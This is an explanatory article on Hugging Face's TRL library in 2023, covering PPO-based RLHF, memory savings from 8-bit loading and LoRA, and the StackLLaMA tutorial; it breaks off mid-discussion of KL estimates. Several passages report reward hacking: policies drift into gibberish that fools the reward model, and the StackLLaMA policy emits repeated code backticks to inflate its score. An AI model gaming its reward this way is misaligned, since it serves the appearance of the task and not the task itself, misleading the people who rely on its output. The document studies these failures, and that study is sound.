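# TRL in 2023: RLHF for a 20-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB GPU, and the StackLLaMA tutorial

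## RLHF and the TRL library before March 2023

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source Python library for training language models after their initial pretraining. It is developed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and maintains widely used software for running them. By version 1.0, TRL offered more than 75 training methods and had three million downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). At the start of 2023 it offered essentially one method, reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. That spring its developers published two worked demonstrations. In one, they trained a 20-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In the other, StackLLaMA, they took Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA through the full procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using questions and answers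 from Stack Exchange.

### The three stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts ordinary text well. A model that predicts text well may still not be useful, since it may continue a question with another question. RLHF is meant to make the model more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of RLHF, describes using it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

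They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to some 13,000 prompts, and the team continued training GPT-3 on these examples with the same next-token objective as before.

Demonstrations show the model what a good answer looks like but not how bad its other answers are. So the contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with its word-predicting layer removed and a single number as its output. Training adjusted the reward model until the response people preferred tended to get the higher number. Rankings were a practical choice, because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), that people struggled to give consistent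 scores on an absolute scale. Even rankings are noisy, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs no further human labels. The model writes responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The ordinary next-token objective doesn't work here because there is no correct text to imitate, only a score for each response.

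InstructGPT's results made RLHF famous. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### One PPO step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models two years later. TRL's version "largely follows" theirs, according to the library's July 2020 PyPI page, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*.

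Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy, the language model being trained, generates a response to each prompt by sampling tokens from its predicted probabilities. Each prompt and response pair then gets a score. TRL only requires the score to be a single number, which can come from any source, such as a reward model, a classifier, a hand-written rule, or a person.

The raw score is a dangerous thing to maximise, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training. The trainer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Ziegler and colleagues write the penalised reward as

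R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response and r(x, y) the score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It writes nothing during training and only supplies probabilities for text the policy has written. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. Over many responses from the policy, the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which gives the shorthand R = r − β·KL.

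Suppose a response scores 2.0, and the policy assigns it about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is about 2.0, which cancels the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three reasons. It keeps the policy's output varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, they asked people to judge only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022), a policy trained without the penalty can drift into gibberish that fools the reward model. The optimal policy under the penalized reward is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model's distribution reweighted by score.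 A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

β was hard to choose by hand because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also used a controller that raises β when the divergence exceeds a target and lowers it when the divergence falls short, changing it by at most 2% per update. TRL adopted the idea, and a later TRL settings file on Hugging Face starts β at 0.2 with a target divergence of 6. The file's default learning rate, 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, is the same one Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks.

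The next problem is credit. A single score for a whole response does not reveal which tokens earned it. TRL attaches a value head to the policy, a small extra output that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing those predictions with what actually arrives gives an advantage for each token:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … , with δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before position t, and V(sₜ) is the value head's prediction of the reward still to come. Rₜ is the reward at that position, which consists of the token's KL penalty and, at the final token, the score. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, though TRL's default of 1 leaves them unchanged. The parameter λ, which defaults to 0.95, controls how much the estimate relies on actual rewards rather than the value head's predictions. A positive Âₜ means the token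 led to a better result than the value head predicted. The value head is trained at the same time to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

Finally the trainer changes the policy's parameters, θ, to increase the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

L(θ) = Êₜ [ min( wₜ(θ) · Âₜ , clip(wₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ ) ]

wₜ(θ) is the probability the policy now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. Êₜ is the average over the tokens in the batch, and clip(…) forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. If a token had a positive advantage, the objective rewards making it more likely, but only up to 1.2 times its old probability. For a token with a negative advantage the incentive stops at 0.8 times. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: where the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the clip does not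 apply and the policy feels the full cost.

PPO uses the clip because it goes over each batch several times (four in Ziegler and colleagues' runs), and the repeated updates overshoot without some restraint. Schulman and colleagues measured the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the same method with no restraint.

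The clip limits how far a single update can move the policy from its previous version, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model over the whole of training. Without the penalty, many small, clipped updates could still add up to a policy that produces gibberish.

### What had to fit in memory

All of this requires several models at once. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists four in the usual arrangement: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic, which does the value head's work as a separate network. Two of them are being trained, which takes memory for gradients and optimiser state as well as weights. The paper puts PPO's memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning, and calls it "infeasible to use for most practitioners". It estimates 220 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, a twenty-fifth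 the size of GPT-3. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives about 280 GB for the same size, but only 2.22 times the memory of fine-tuning. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but both are more than double the memory of an 80 GB data-centre card.

InstructGPT's RLHF training took 60 petaflop/s-days, which is little compute compared with pretraining. But a team couldn't repeat the work on one ordinary GPU, even slowly, because the models wouldn't fit in its memory. The team needed a cluster and engineers who could split the models across it.

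TRL did not need a fourth network for the value function, because its value head sat on top of the policy and shared nearly all of the policy's weights. It still needed two full copies of the language model, plus whatever supplied the score.

Data and software were also scarce. According to Hugging Face's 2022 article, RLHF usually took around 50,000 labelled preference samples, probably more than an academic laboratory could afford. The article identified only one large public dataset for general-purpose RLHF, from Anthropic. OpenAI had released code with the 2019 paper, but it worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, while the main experiments had used a 774-million-parameter model.

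### TRL from 2020 to February 2023

Leandro von Werra, later of Hugging Face, started TRL to explore that last problem. The release list in piwheels' *trl* dates version 0.0.1 to 30 March 2020. He reimplemented the method of Ziegler and colleagues in PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, and built on Hugging Face's transformers library so that users could load a pretrained model in one line of code. TRL supported only GPT-2, and von Werra wrote it as a set of notebooks, which are documents that mix code with commentary.

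Its main demonstration trained GPT-2 to write favourable film reviews. GPT-2 completed reviews from the IMDB website given their first few words, and a BERT classifier trained to tell positive IMDB reviews from negative ones supplied the reward. According to *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a write-up of the run on the experiment-logging service Weights & Biases, each step produced and scored 256 reviews, and the run took about two hours on one Nvidia P6000 card. Rewards were mediocre and widely scattered for roughly the first ten steps. After that, a large group of reviews earned high rewards and the average kept rising.

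The write-up reports that PPO exploited quirks in how the transformers library generates text, and that plots of the two models' token probabilities helped track down the problem. A later version, Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the PPO update took most of the time in each step, followed by text generation.

This was a good test of the software because it was cheap and easy to check by eye, but it was incomplete as RLHF because no person judged anything during training. The design closely resembles a warm-up experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, who used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as a stand-in for human labellers. They also trained a model on 5,000 human comparisons, and labellers preferred its continuations to those of the classifier-trained model 77% of the time. GPT-2's rising reward curve therefore shows that the PPO loop worked,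 but it is little evidence of whether people would like the reviews.

Releases then slowed. Version 0.0.3 came out in February 2021, version 0.1.0 in May 2022, and the next release eight months later. Between those last two, at the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hugging Face's article, which von Werra co-wrote that December, presents ChatGPT as the latest success of RLHF and lists three main open tools for newcomers. RL4LMs offered a choice of algorithms. TRLX had begun as a fork of TRL, and its developers at CarperAI had already extended it to handle models of 33 billion parameters. TRL, by then behind its own fork, is listed as the basic option for running PPO on Hugging Face models.

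Version 0.2.0 followed on 25 January 2023, with the first contributions from Younes Belkada, Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Tristan Thrush of Hugging Face. The team dropped the notebook system, added automated tests and proper documentation, and connected TRL to accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running one training script on several GPUs. The release extended support from GPT-2 to other decoder models, the family that includes nearly all chat models, and to encoder-decoder models such as T5. The manual for the release, Hugging Face's *TRL*, names BLOOM and GPT-Neo alongside GPT-2. A new function let the reference model share with the policy the layers that training would leave unchanged.

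"Relaunch" describes this only loosely. The word fits the long gaps between releases and the amount of code that changed, but nobody had withdrawn TRL, and its name, algorithm and film-review example all carried over. In August 2023 the code was still under von Werra's personal account, and the citation in PyPI's *TRL* gave the year as 2020 and listed him first. In 2026, Hugging Face counted the library's age from the first commit and described years of iteration. The company's staff took over and rebuilt a colleague's side project when many more people wanted it. The dates suggest that they sped up because of ChatGPT, but do not show when the work began.

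Version 0.3.0, developed in February and released on 1 March, added training in a 16-bit number format, an option to process a batch in smaller pieces, and an example that used reinforcement learning to make a model's output less toxic. These changes helped slightly with larger models. Of the changes in the two releases, only layer sharing reduced the number of weights held in memory, and only for layers the user was willing to leave untrained.

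## Running RLHF on a 20-billion-parameter model with a 24 GB card

On 9 March 2023, eight days after TRL 0.3.0, Hugging Face published *Fine-tuning 20B LLMs with RLHF on a 24GB consumer GPU*. The post accompanied TRL 0.4.0, in which Edward Beeching connected TRL to PEFT, the company's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. According to the release notes, users could now train GPT-NeoX-20B, which takes up 40 GB in a 16-bit format, on a consumer card with 24 GB. Nvidia sold 24 GB cards, such as the RTX 3090, for gaming PCs.

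### What ordinary PPO would have needed

GPT-NeoX-20B comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The model's page, *gpt-neox-20b*, lists 20,554,567,680 parameters in 44 layers. The weights take 82 GB at four bytes per parameter (32-bit numbers), 41 GB at two bytes, and 20.6 GB at one byte. Only the one-byte version fits on the 24 GB card.

Training needs much more memory than the weights alone. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, at four bytes each. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* adds those eight bytes to two for the weight itself and arrives at 70 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The same calculation for GPT-NeoX gives 206 GB. Gradients, which the documentation leaves out, add 41 GB in 16-bit, and a second copy of the model as the reference adds another 41 GB. The total is about 288 GB, the capacity of twelve 24 GB cards.

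Even that estimate is low, because it assumes only one trained model and one frozen one, and it ignores activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for each token. *How To Fine-Tune GPT-NeoX*, a commercial guide, recommended at least eight A100, A40 or A6000 cards, with a combined 320 GB of memory or more, for fine-tuning the model on local hardware without reinforcement learning. The guide's publisher sold a hosted alternative, so it had an incentive to overstate the requirement, but the figure is consistent with the estimate.

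### 8-bit loading

TRL 0.4.0 fit the weights on the card by storing them as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. The basic method multiplies a row of numbers by a scale factor that turns the largest into 127, then rounds each result to the nearest whole number. If the largest number in the row is 0.5, a value of 0.1 becomes 25, which converts back to 0.098, close enough to the original. If the row also contains a 20, 0.1 becomes 1, which converts back to 0.157, and 0.05 becomes zero.

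Large language models do produce such outliers, mostly in the values passed between layers and mostly in the same few dimensions. At each matrix multiplication, LLM.int8(), the method behind TRL's 8-bit loading, picks out the dimensions with large values, multiplies them in 16-bit and the rest in 8-bit, and adds the two results. Because outlier dimensions are rare, the model still needs only about one byte per weight. The true total is slightly above 20.6 GB because the method converts the large matrices but leaves smaller parts, such as the token embeddings, in 16-bit.

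Storing the weights in 8 bits saves memory, but training them directly isn't useful. A single PPO update changes a weight by far less than the gap between two neighbouring integers, so rounding would erase the change. TRL therefore kept the 8-bit weights frozen and trained a small addition to them.

### LoRA

The addition was a Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) adapter. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second path:

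h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

The matrix A has r rows and compresses the input to r numbers, which the matrix B, with r columns, expands to the size of the layer's output. Training changes only A and B. The rank r sets how many numbers the adapter can learn, and α scales its effect. B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. According to Hugging Face's PEFT documentation, this lets the model learn new behaviour gradually without disturbing what it already does.

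LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task takes a fairly simple change to each matrix, one that r directions can express. Later researchers tested how much this restriction reduces quality, and the memory savings are easy to calculate.

Each layer of GPT-NeoX computes its attention queries, keys and values with a single matrix. The matrix turns 6,144 numbers into 18,432, so it has about 113 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (6,144 + 18,432) = 393,216 trainable parameters. The adapters for all 44 layers have 17.3 million, or 0.08% of the model.

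An adapter file that Beeching uploaded to Hugging Face under the account name edbeeching, *gpt-neox-20b-imdb-lora-lr5e-4*, matches this count. It is 69.2 MB and stores 32-bit numbers, and 17.3 million of them at four bytes each take 69.2 MB. Hagatiana's *gpt-neo-125M-imdb-16r-lora*, an adapter that someone else trained on one of Beeching's smaller models, also has rank 16, with α at 32, so its scaling factor α/r is 2. The file in another of Beeching's uploads, *gpt-neox-20b-imdb_adapter-lr5e-4-imdb-peft*, is 138 MB, which is what rank 32 on the same matrices would produce, so rank 16 was not the only setting in use.

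Weights, gradients and optimiser state for the rank-16 adapter take 16 bytes per parameter, or 0.28 GB. For the full model, they would have taken about 247 GB. LoRA saves less memory on activations. The trainer has to pass gradients back through every frozen layer above an adapter in the first layer to adjust it, which requires those layers' activations.

### One set of weights for two models

That left the reference model. A second 8-bit copy would have taken another 20.6 GB and ruled out the 24 GB card.

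LoRA makes the second copy of the model unnecessary. The base weights never change, so switching the adapter off gives the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *LLMs Fine-tuning 学习笔记(一)*, a reader's notes in Chinese on the March post, describes the PEFT function that turns the adapter on and off. After generating its responses, the model processes each one twice, with the adapter on to get the policy's probabilities and with it off to get the reference model's. The adapter has no effect at the start, so on the first step the two sets of probabilities are identical and the KL penalty is zero.

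The switch adds almost no time, because PPO has to run the reference model on every response anyway. It also goes further than the layer sharing in TRL 0.2.0, because the policy and the reference model share all the base weights and the adapter can still alter every layer.

| Held in memory | Ordinary PPO in 16-bit | 8-bit loading with a rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 41 GB | 20.6 GB |
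| Adapter weights | none | 0.07 GB |
| Gradients | 41 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Optimiser state | 164 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Reference model | 41 GB | none |
| Total before activations | 288 GB | 20.8 GB |

CarperAI's trlX, the fork of TRL, had some of these ideas first. It could keep a frozen copy of only the layers it was training and share the rest between the policy and the reference model. The January 2023 log *trlx LORA support* lists the settings for a PPO run with LoRA on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a sentiment reward. The run used batches of 8 and sequences of 48 tokens, and trained adapters with eight layers unfrozen. The listed settings don't include 8-bit loading. Its developers said training looked more stable with LoRA.

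trlX was also the stronger tool for people with more hardware. Its project page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, lists GPT-NeoX-20B among the models that users could train with its standard trainers, and offers separate Nvidia-based trainers for anything larger. TRL's contribution in March was therefore narrower than "RLHF for 20B models". Its developers combined LoRA with 8-bit loading and complete weight sharing, and so brought the requirement down to one small card.

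### The three scripts

Hugging Face split the work into three scripts. Its guide to them, *Examples of using peft and trl to finetune 8-bit models*, describes the task as producing positive film reviews, the same task as in the earlier GPT-2 demonstration.

The first script trains a LoRA adapter on IMDB reviews with the next-token objective. GPT-NeoX is a plain pretrained model, so this stage serves as supervised fine-tuning and teaches it to write like a reviewer. The second script merges the adapter into the base model by replacing each adapted weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, then uploads the result. The third loads the merged model in 8-bit, attaches a new adapter and trains it with PPO.

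The merge has to come before PPO because of the shared reference model. If a user skipped it and let PPO continue training the review adapter, switching the adapter off would restore the original GPT-NeoX, which has not been fine-tuned on film reviews. The KL penalty would measure drift from that model, so it would penalize the policy for writing like a reviewer as well as for changes that raise the reward. After the merge, the base weights already contain the review training, and switching off the new adapter gives the right reference. The documentation for serp-ai's *LLaMA 8bit LoRA*, which copied the merge script and adapted it for LLaMA, lists the PPO stage as one reason to merge. Its other reasons include faster text generation and having one model to handle instead of two.

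Merging the adapter into the base model takes more memory than the 24 GB card named in the post's title. The serp-ai copy of the script loads the base model in 16-bit, which is sensible because many of the adapter's changes are so small that rounding would erase them if they were added to 8-bit weights. GPT-NeoX takes 41 GB in 16-bit, so someone following the recipe at home would need to merge in the computer's main memory, with well over 41 GB available, or download a model that someone had already merged.

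Beeching's uploads made the second option possible. The files in edbeeching's *gpt-neox-20b-imdb_adapter-lr5e-4* (2023) record a training run on reviews that finished on 1 March, and edbeeching's *gpt-neox-20b-imdb-lora-lr5e-5-adapter-merged* (2023) is a merged model from 8 March, the day before the post. The names of this model and a second merged model, edbeeching's *gpt-neox-20b-imdb-lora-lr5e-4-adapter-merged*, suggest that the developers tried learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. The release notes advertised how easily users could share their RLHF adapters, and a 69 MB file is easy to share. But an adapter from the PPO stage is only useful on top of the merged model it was trained with, so the recipient also needs that 41 GB model.

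### How far the claim holds

The memory claim is believable, but the fit is tight. The 20.8 GB in the table leaves about 3 GB on a 24 GB card, or closer to 5 GB given that card makers use binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger. Activations, the sentiment classifier and the text being generated all have to fit in that space.

Text generation alone can fill the memory left after the model is loaded. As the model generates a response, it stores a key and a value for every token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. For GPT-NeoX in 16-bit, that takes 2 × 44 × 6,144 × 2 bytes, or about 1.1 MB per token. Sixteen reviews of 50 tokens each need 0.9 GB. Sixteen chatbot answers of 500 tokens each would need 8.7 GB, and the run would crash unless the user reduced the batch size.

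In the StackLLaMA tutorial the next month, the developers gave a rule of thumb for this kind of training: allow 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, depending on batch size and sequence length. GPT-NeoX would therefore need 25 to 29 GB. A 24 GB card holds 25.8 GB in the same decimal units, so only the bottom of the range fits. The recipe worked at 20 billion parameters because film reviews can be short. A user whose task needed longer texts would have had to choose a smaller model or a card with more memory.

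"RLHF" in the title is harder to defend, because the reward came from a sentiment classifier, as in the GPT-2 demonstration, and not from a model of human preferences. The guide's example is a version of DistilBERT trained on IMDB reviews. Using a classifier this small also saved memory, since DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters and takes up 0.3 GB or less. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, which would need 6 GB even in 8-bit. It would not have fitted on this card beside GPT-NeoX unless it too had shared the frozen weights.

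Neither the release notes nor the guide gives a batch size, response length, training time or reward curve for the 20-billion-parameter run, so there is also little to show how well the training worked. Von Werra had at least published a reward curve and a running time for the GPT-2 run. The missing training time matters because a 20-billion-parameter model generates text slowly on one consumer card, and a setup that fits in memory can still be too slow to be useful.

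At least one outsider, superzzp, seems to have followed the recipe to the end. The name of their upload, *gpt-neox-20B-imdb-lora-adapter-merged-2-ppo-sentiment*, matches the recipe's three stages in order, but the upload has no description or results.

Users following the guide in March 2023 had to install the development versions of PEFT and transformers from GitHub, because the recipe depended on features that were not yet in the standard releases.

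### Using more than one card

TRL 0.4 offered two ways to use several GPUs. Under data parallelism, each card holds the whole 8-bit model and works on its own share of the prompts. Users had to change one line of code so that each process loaded the model onto its own card. The cards need to exchange only the adapter's gradients, which are small. But according to the guide, the entire training process must still fit on a single device. Four 24 GB cards could therefore process reviews faster than one, but could not train a larger model.

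For models above 60 billion parameters, the guide recommends what it calls naive pipeline parallelism. The user splits the model's layers across several cards, and each card passes its results to the next. This makes room for a bigger model, but each card is mostly idle while the others compute, so two cards are roughly as fast as one. Users also could not combine this method with data parallelism. The guide's example script runs a 1-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, although a model that small does not need to be split. trlX supported more efficient ways of splitting a model, so a team with a cluster had good reason to prefer it.

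The 20-billion-parameter demonstration paired a compressed, frozen model with a small trained adapter. As of June 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still recommends this approach, combining PEFT with 8-bit or 4-bit loading to save memory. The 4-bit version, QLoRA, would shrink the weights of GPT-NeoX to about 10 GB, leaving more than half of a 24 GB card free. PyTorch's *Finetune LLMs on your own consumer hardware* describes using the same family of tools to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a 16 GB Nvidia T4, which Google offers for free through Colab.

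## StackLLaMA: the full pipeline on Stack Exchange answers

The March demonstration took its reward from a sentiment classifier. In *StackLLaMA*, a tutorial Hugging Face published on 5 April 2023, Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and five co-authors instead trained a reward model on human judgements and took one model through all three stages of RLHF. They started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the smallest in a family of models that Meta was giving to people who applied for access. They wanted to start with a capable model because, in their view, RLHF only adjusts how a model responds. The finished model, also called StackLLaMA, answers questions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers.

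### Votes in place of hired raters

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, and Stack Exchange readers had already done something similar for free. They vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. The developers turned this record into a score with a formula that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had used at the AI company Anthropic:

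score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total gets −1 instead.

Suppose a question has an accepted answer with 30 votes and another answer with 5. For the first, log₂(31) is 4.95, which rounds to 5, and acceptance adds 1 to make 6. For the second, log₂(6) is 2.58, which rounds to 3. The pair goes into the dataset with the first answer marked as better, and the size of the gap between their scores is not used after that.

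On this scale, acceptance is worth about as much as doubling an answer's votes. The logarithm also makes each additional vote count for less. An answer with two votes scores higher than an answer with one, but answers with 89 and 45 votes tie, and tied answers don't form a pair.

A win by two votes to one could easily be chance. To test whether such narrow margins make worse training data, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorted Stack Exchange pairs by vote gap and compared reward models trained on each group. Gaps of one or two votes gave similar results to wider gaps on most benchmarks, but on RewardBench their accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% to 86% for wider gaps. Narrow margins therefore seem to make the training data only slightly worse.

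A question with 20 answers has 190 possible pairs, so the developers kept at most ten pairs per question. They also converted the answers from HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format, to make the model's output easier to read. The resulting dataset, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, has more than ten million entries. Other papers reused it, starting with *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* in June 2023.

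### Supervised fine-tuning

The developers first fine-tuned LLaMA on a subset of the Stack Exchange answers, using packing to save computation. A GPU processes a batch of texts as a rectangular block, which normally means padding the short texts to the length of the longest. Three texts of 300, 500 and 1,000 tokens would fill a block of 3,000 positions, with 1,200 of them, or 40%, wasted on padding. With packing, the trainer joins the texts end to end, separated by an end-of-text token, and cuts the result into chunks as long as the model can handle, so every position holds a real token. Some chunks begin or end in the middle of an answer, but this matters little with millions of answers. For small datasets, the developers suggested ordinary padding.

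For the rest, the developers followed the March recipe, training a rank-16 adapter for a few thousand steps and then merging it. In all three stages, they put "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" before the response, so that the reward model would score text in the format it was trained on.

### The reward model

In principle, people could rate the policy's responses after every update. The developers ruled this out because training needs a great many ratings and would stall while people read. They trained a reward model on the votes instead, using a loss that compares two answers to the same question:

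loss = −log σ( r(x, yⱼ) − r(x, yₖ) )

Here x is the question, yⱼ the answer with the higher vote score, yₖ the other answer, and r the reward model's output. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which here is the reward model's estimate of the probability that readers preferred yⱼ.

If the reward model gives the better answer 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Wrong orderings also produce larger corrections, because the correction is proportional to one minus the estimated probability, which is 0.73 for the wrong ordering and 0.27 for the right one.

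The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The tutorial's PPO script therefore subtracts a fixed baseline from each score.

The reward model was also a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a LoRA adapter, this time of rank 8. The developers trained it for one pass over 100,000 answer pairs, at most 1% of the dataset, in batches of four, which took a few hours on eight A100s. On 50,000 held-out pairs, it picked the higher-scoring answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

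Hugging Face defended the reward model's accuracy by saying that the task is hard for people too. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which gives that defense some support. But they were comparing different texts under written instructions, so the two figures don't show that this reward model was close to the human limit.

### What the votes taught it

The accuracy figure doesn't show which qualities the reward model had learned to score highly. According to *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng et al., 2023), votes broadly track how useful an answer is, but they also depend on its position on the page and its presentation, and answers that are already popular attract more votes. A company can instruct the raters it hires to judge specific qualities, such as accuracy or safety, but Stack Exchange voters had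 no such instructions.

Length is a particular problem because longer answers tend to get more votes. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, the models relied on length more than the voters did, especially very early in training, when accuracy was 82% on pairs where readers preferred the longer answer and only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose slowly with further training. Each training step used about 10,000 pairs, so the 100,000 pairs used for StackLLaMA's reward model would be enough for about ten steps. Wang and colleagues used different base models, but the comparison suggests that the training of StackLLaMA's reward model ended while it still relied a good deal on length.

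Askell and colleagues had run into a related problem. Their reward models transferred poorly to new tasks when trained with only a pairwise loss, and they suspected that the models were learning "trivial" features such as length. Adding the next-token objective on the better answer helped. They also used votes only for a first stage of training, on 5.8 million Stack Exchange pairs, before training further on smaller sets of human preferences for the task they cared about. StackLLaMA borrowed their formula but trained its reward model with only a pairwise loss and used votes as its only source of human judgement.

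In one test, Rosset and colleagues ran StackLLaMA's reward model on 17,622 pairs of answers written by WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the web. People had expressed a clear preference within each pair, and the reward model agreed with them 56.1% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer did slightly better, at 56.7%.

Another of their tests mixed the real answers to a Stack Exchange question with about 40 answers to related questions, and the reward model had to rank the most upvoted real answer first. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.27, equivalent to placing that answer about fourth every time. Rosset's team trained a much smaller model, of 220 million parameters, on votes alone and got 0.31. Adding off-topic answers to its training pairs raised the score to 0.64. People who post on Stack Exchange are nearly always trying to answer the question, so training only on their answers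 gives a model almost no examples of text that doesn't address it.

The vote-only model also gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. This matters for RLHF because the reward model scores only machine-written text during PPO. Stack Exchange voters had compared only answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked responses from the models under development.

Votes can still be a good source of preferences. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and the Stack Exchange version did best on all five benchmarks. It came close to a well-regarded open reward model and beat it on two of the five. Stack Exchange was therefore a good choice of dataset for StackLLaMA, although its developers used little of the data.

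### The PPO run

The final stage reused the March setup, but with the fine-tuned LLaMA as the shared base and the new reward model instead of the sentiment classifier. The reward model's output is still named a sentiment score in the tutorial's code, a leftover from the film-review script.

The run took 20 hours on 24 A100s with 80 GB each, using data parallelism. The average reward rose and then levelled off after about 1,000 steps. The developers wrote that the released model came out of "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps", and they described three of the problems they ran into.

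### Repeated code marks

In some runs the reward rose suddenly. When the developers read the responses, they found mostly repeated strings of three backticks, which open and close code blocks in Markdown.

Stack Exchange answers that contain code usually rank higher than answers that don't, and the reward model had learned this. Among real answers, code is a reasonable clue to quality, since someone who posts code has often solved the problem. But hardly anyone posts an answer made up only of code marks, so the training pairs didn't teach the reward model that the marks are worthless on their own.

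PPO finds such gaps by trial and error. When a response with an extra code mark scores higher than the value head predicted, the update makes the policy more likely to write code marks. The next batch contains more of them and scores higher, and the cycle repeats until code marks displace the answer.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, and the developers saw the problem only rarely. But the penalty works only while β times the divergence is greater than the extra score. Each further repetition may also add little to the penalty, because after fifty code marks in a row, the reference model would probably predict another.

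### Negative KL estimates

The KL penalty also caused a failure. A true KL divergence is never negative, but TRL can't compute it exactly for whole responses, because that would require summing over every response the model could write. Instead, it estimates the divergence from the log ratio in the penalty formula, using only the tokens the policy wrote. The estimate is noisy and can fall below zero, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out. Its average is still correct, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting it from the reward also pushes the policy in the right direction on average.

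Both results assume that the tokens are random draws from the policy's probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a response the policy can only stop or write another word. It gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. If the policy stops, the estimate is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If it continues, the estimate is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Under ordinary sampling it stops nine times in ten, so the average is 0.37 and the policy receives a penalty for differing from the reference model.

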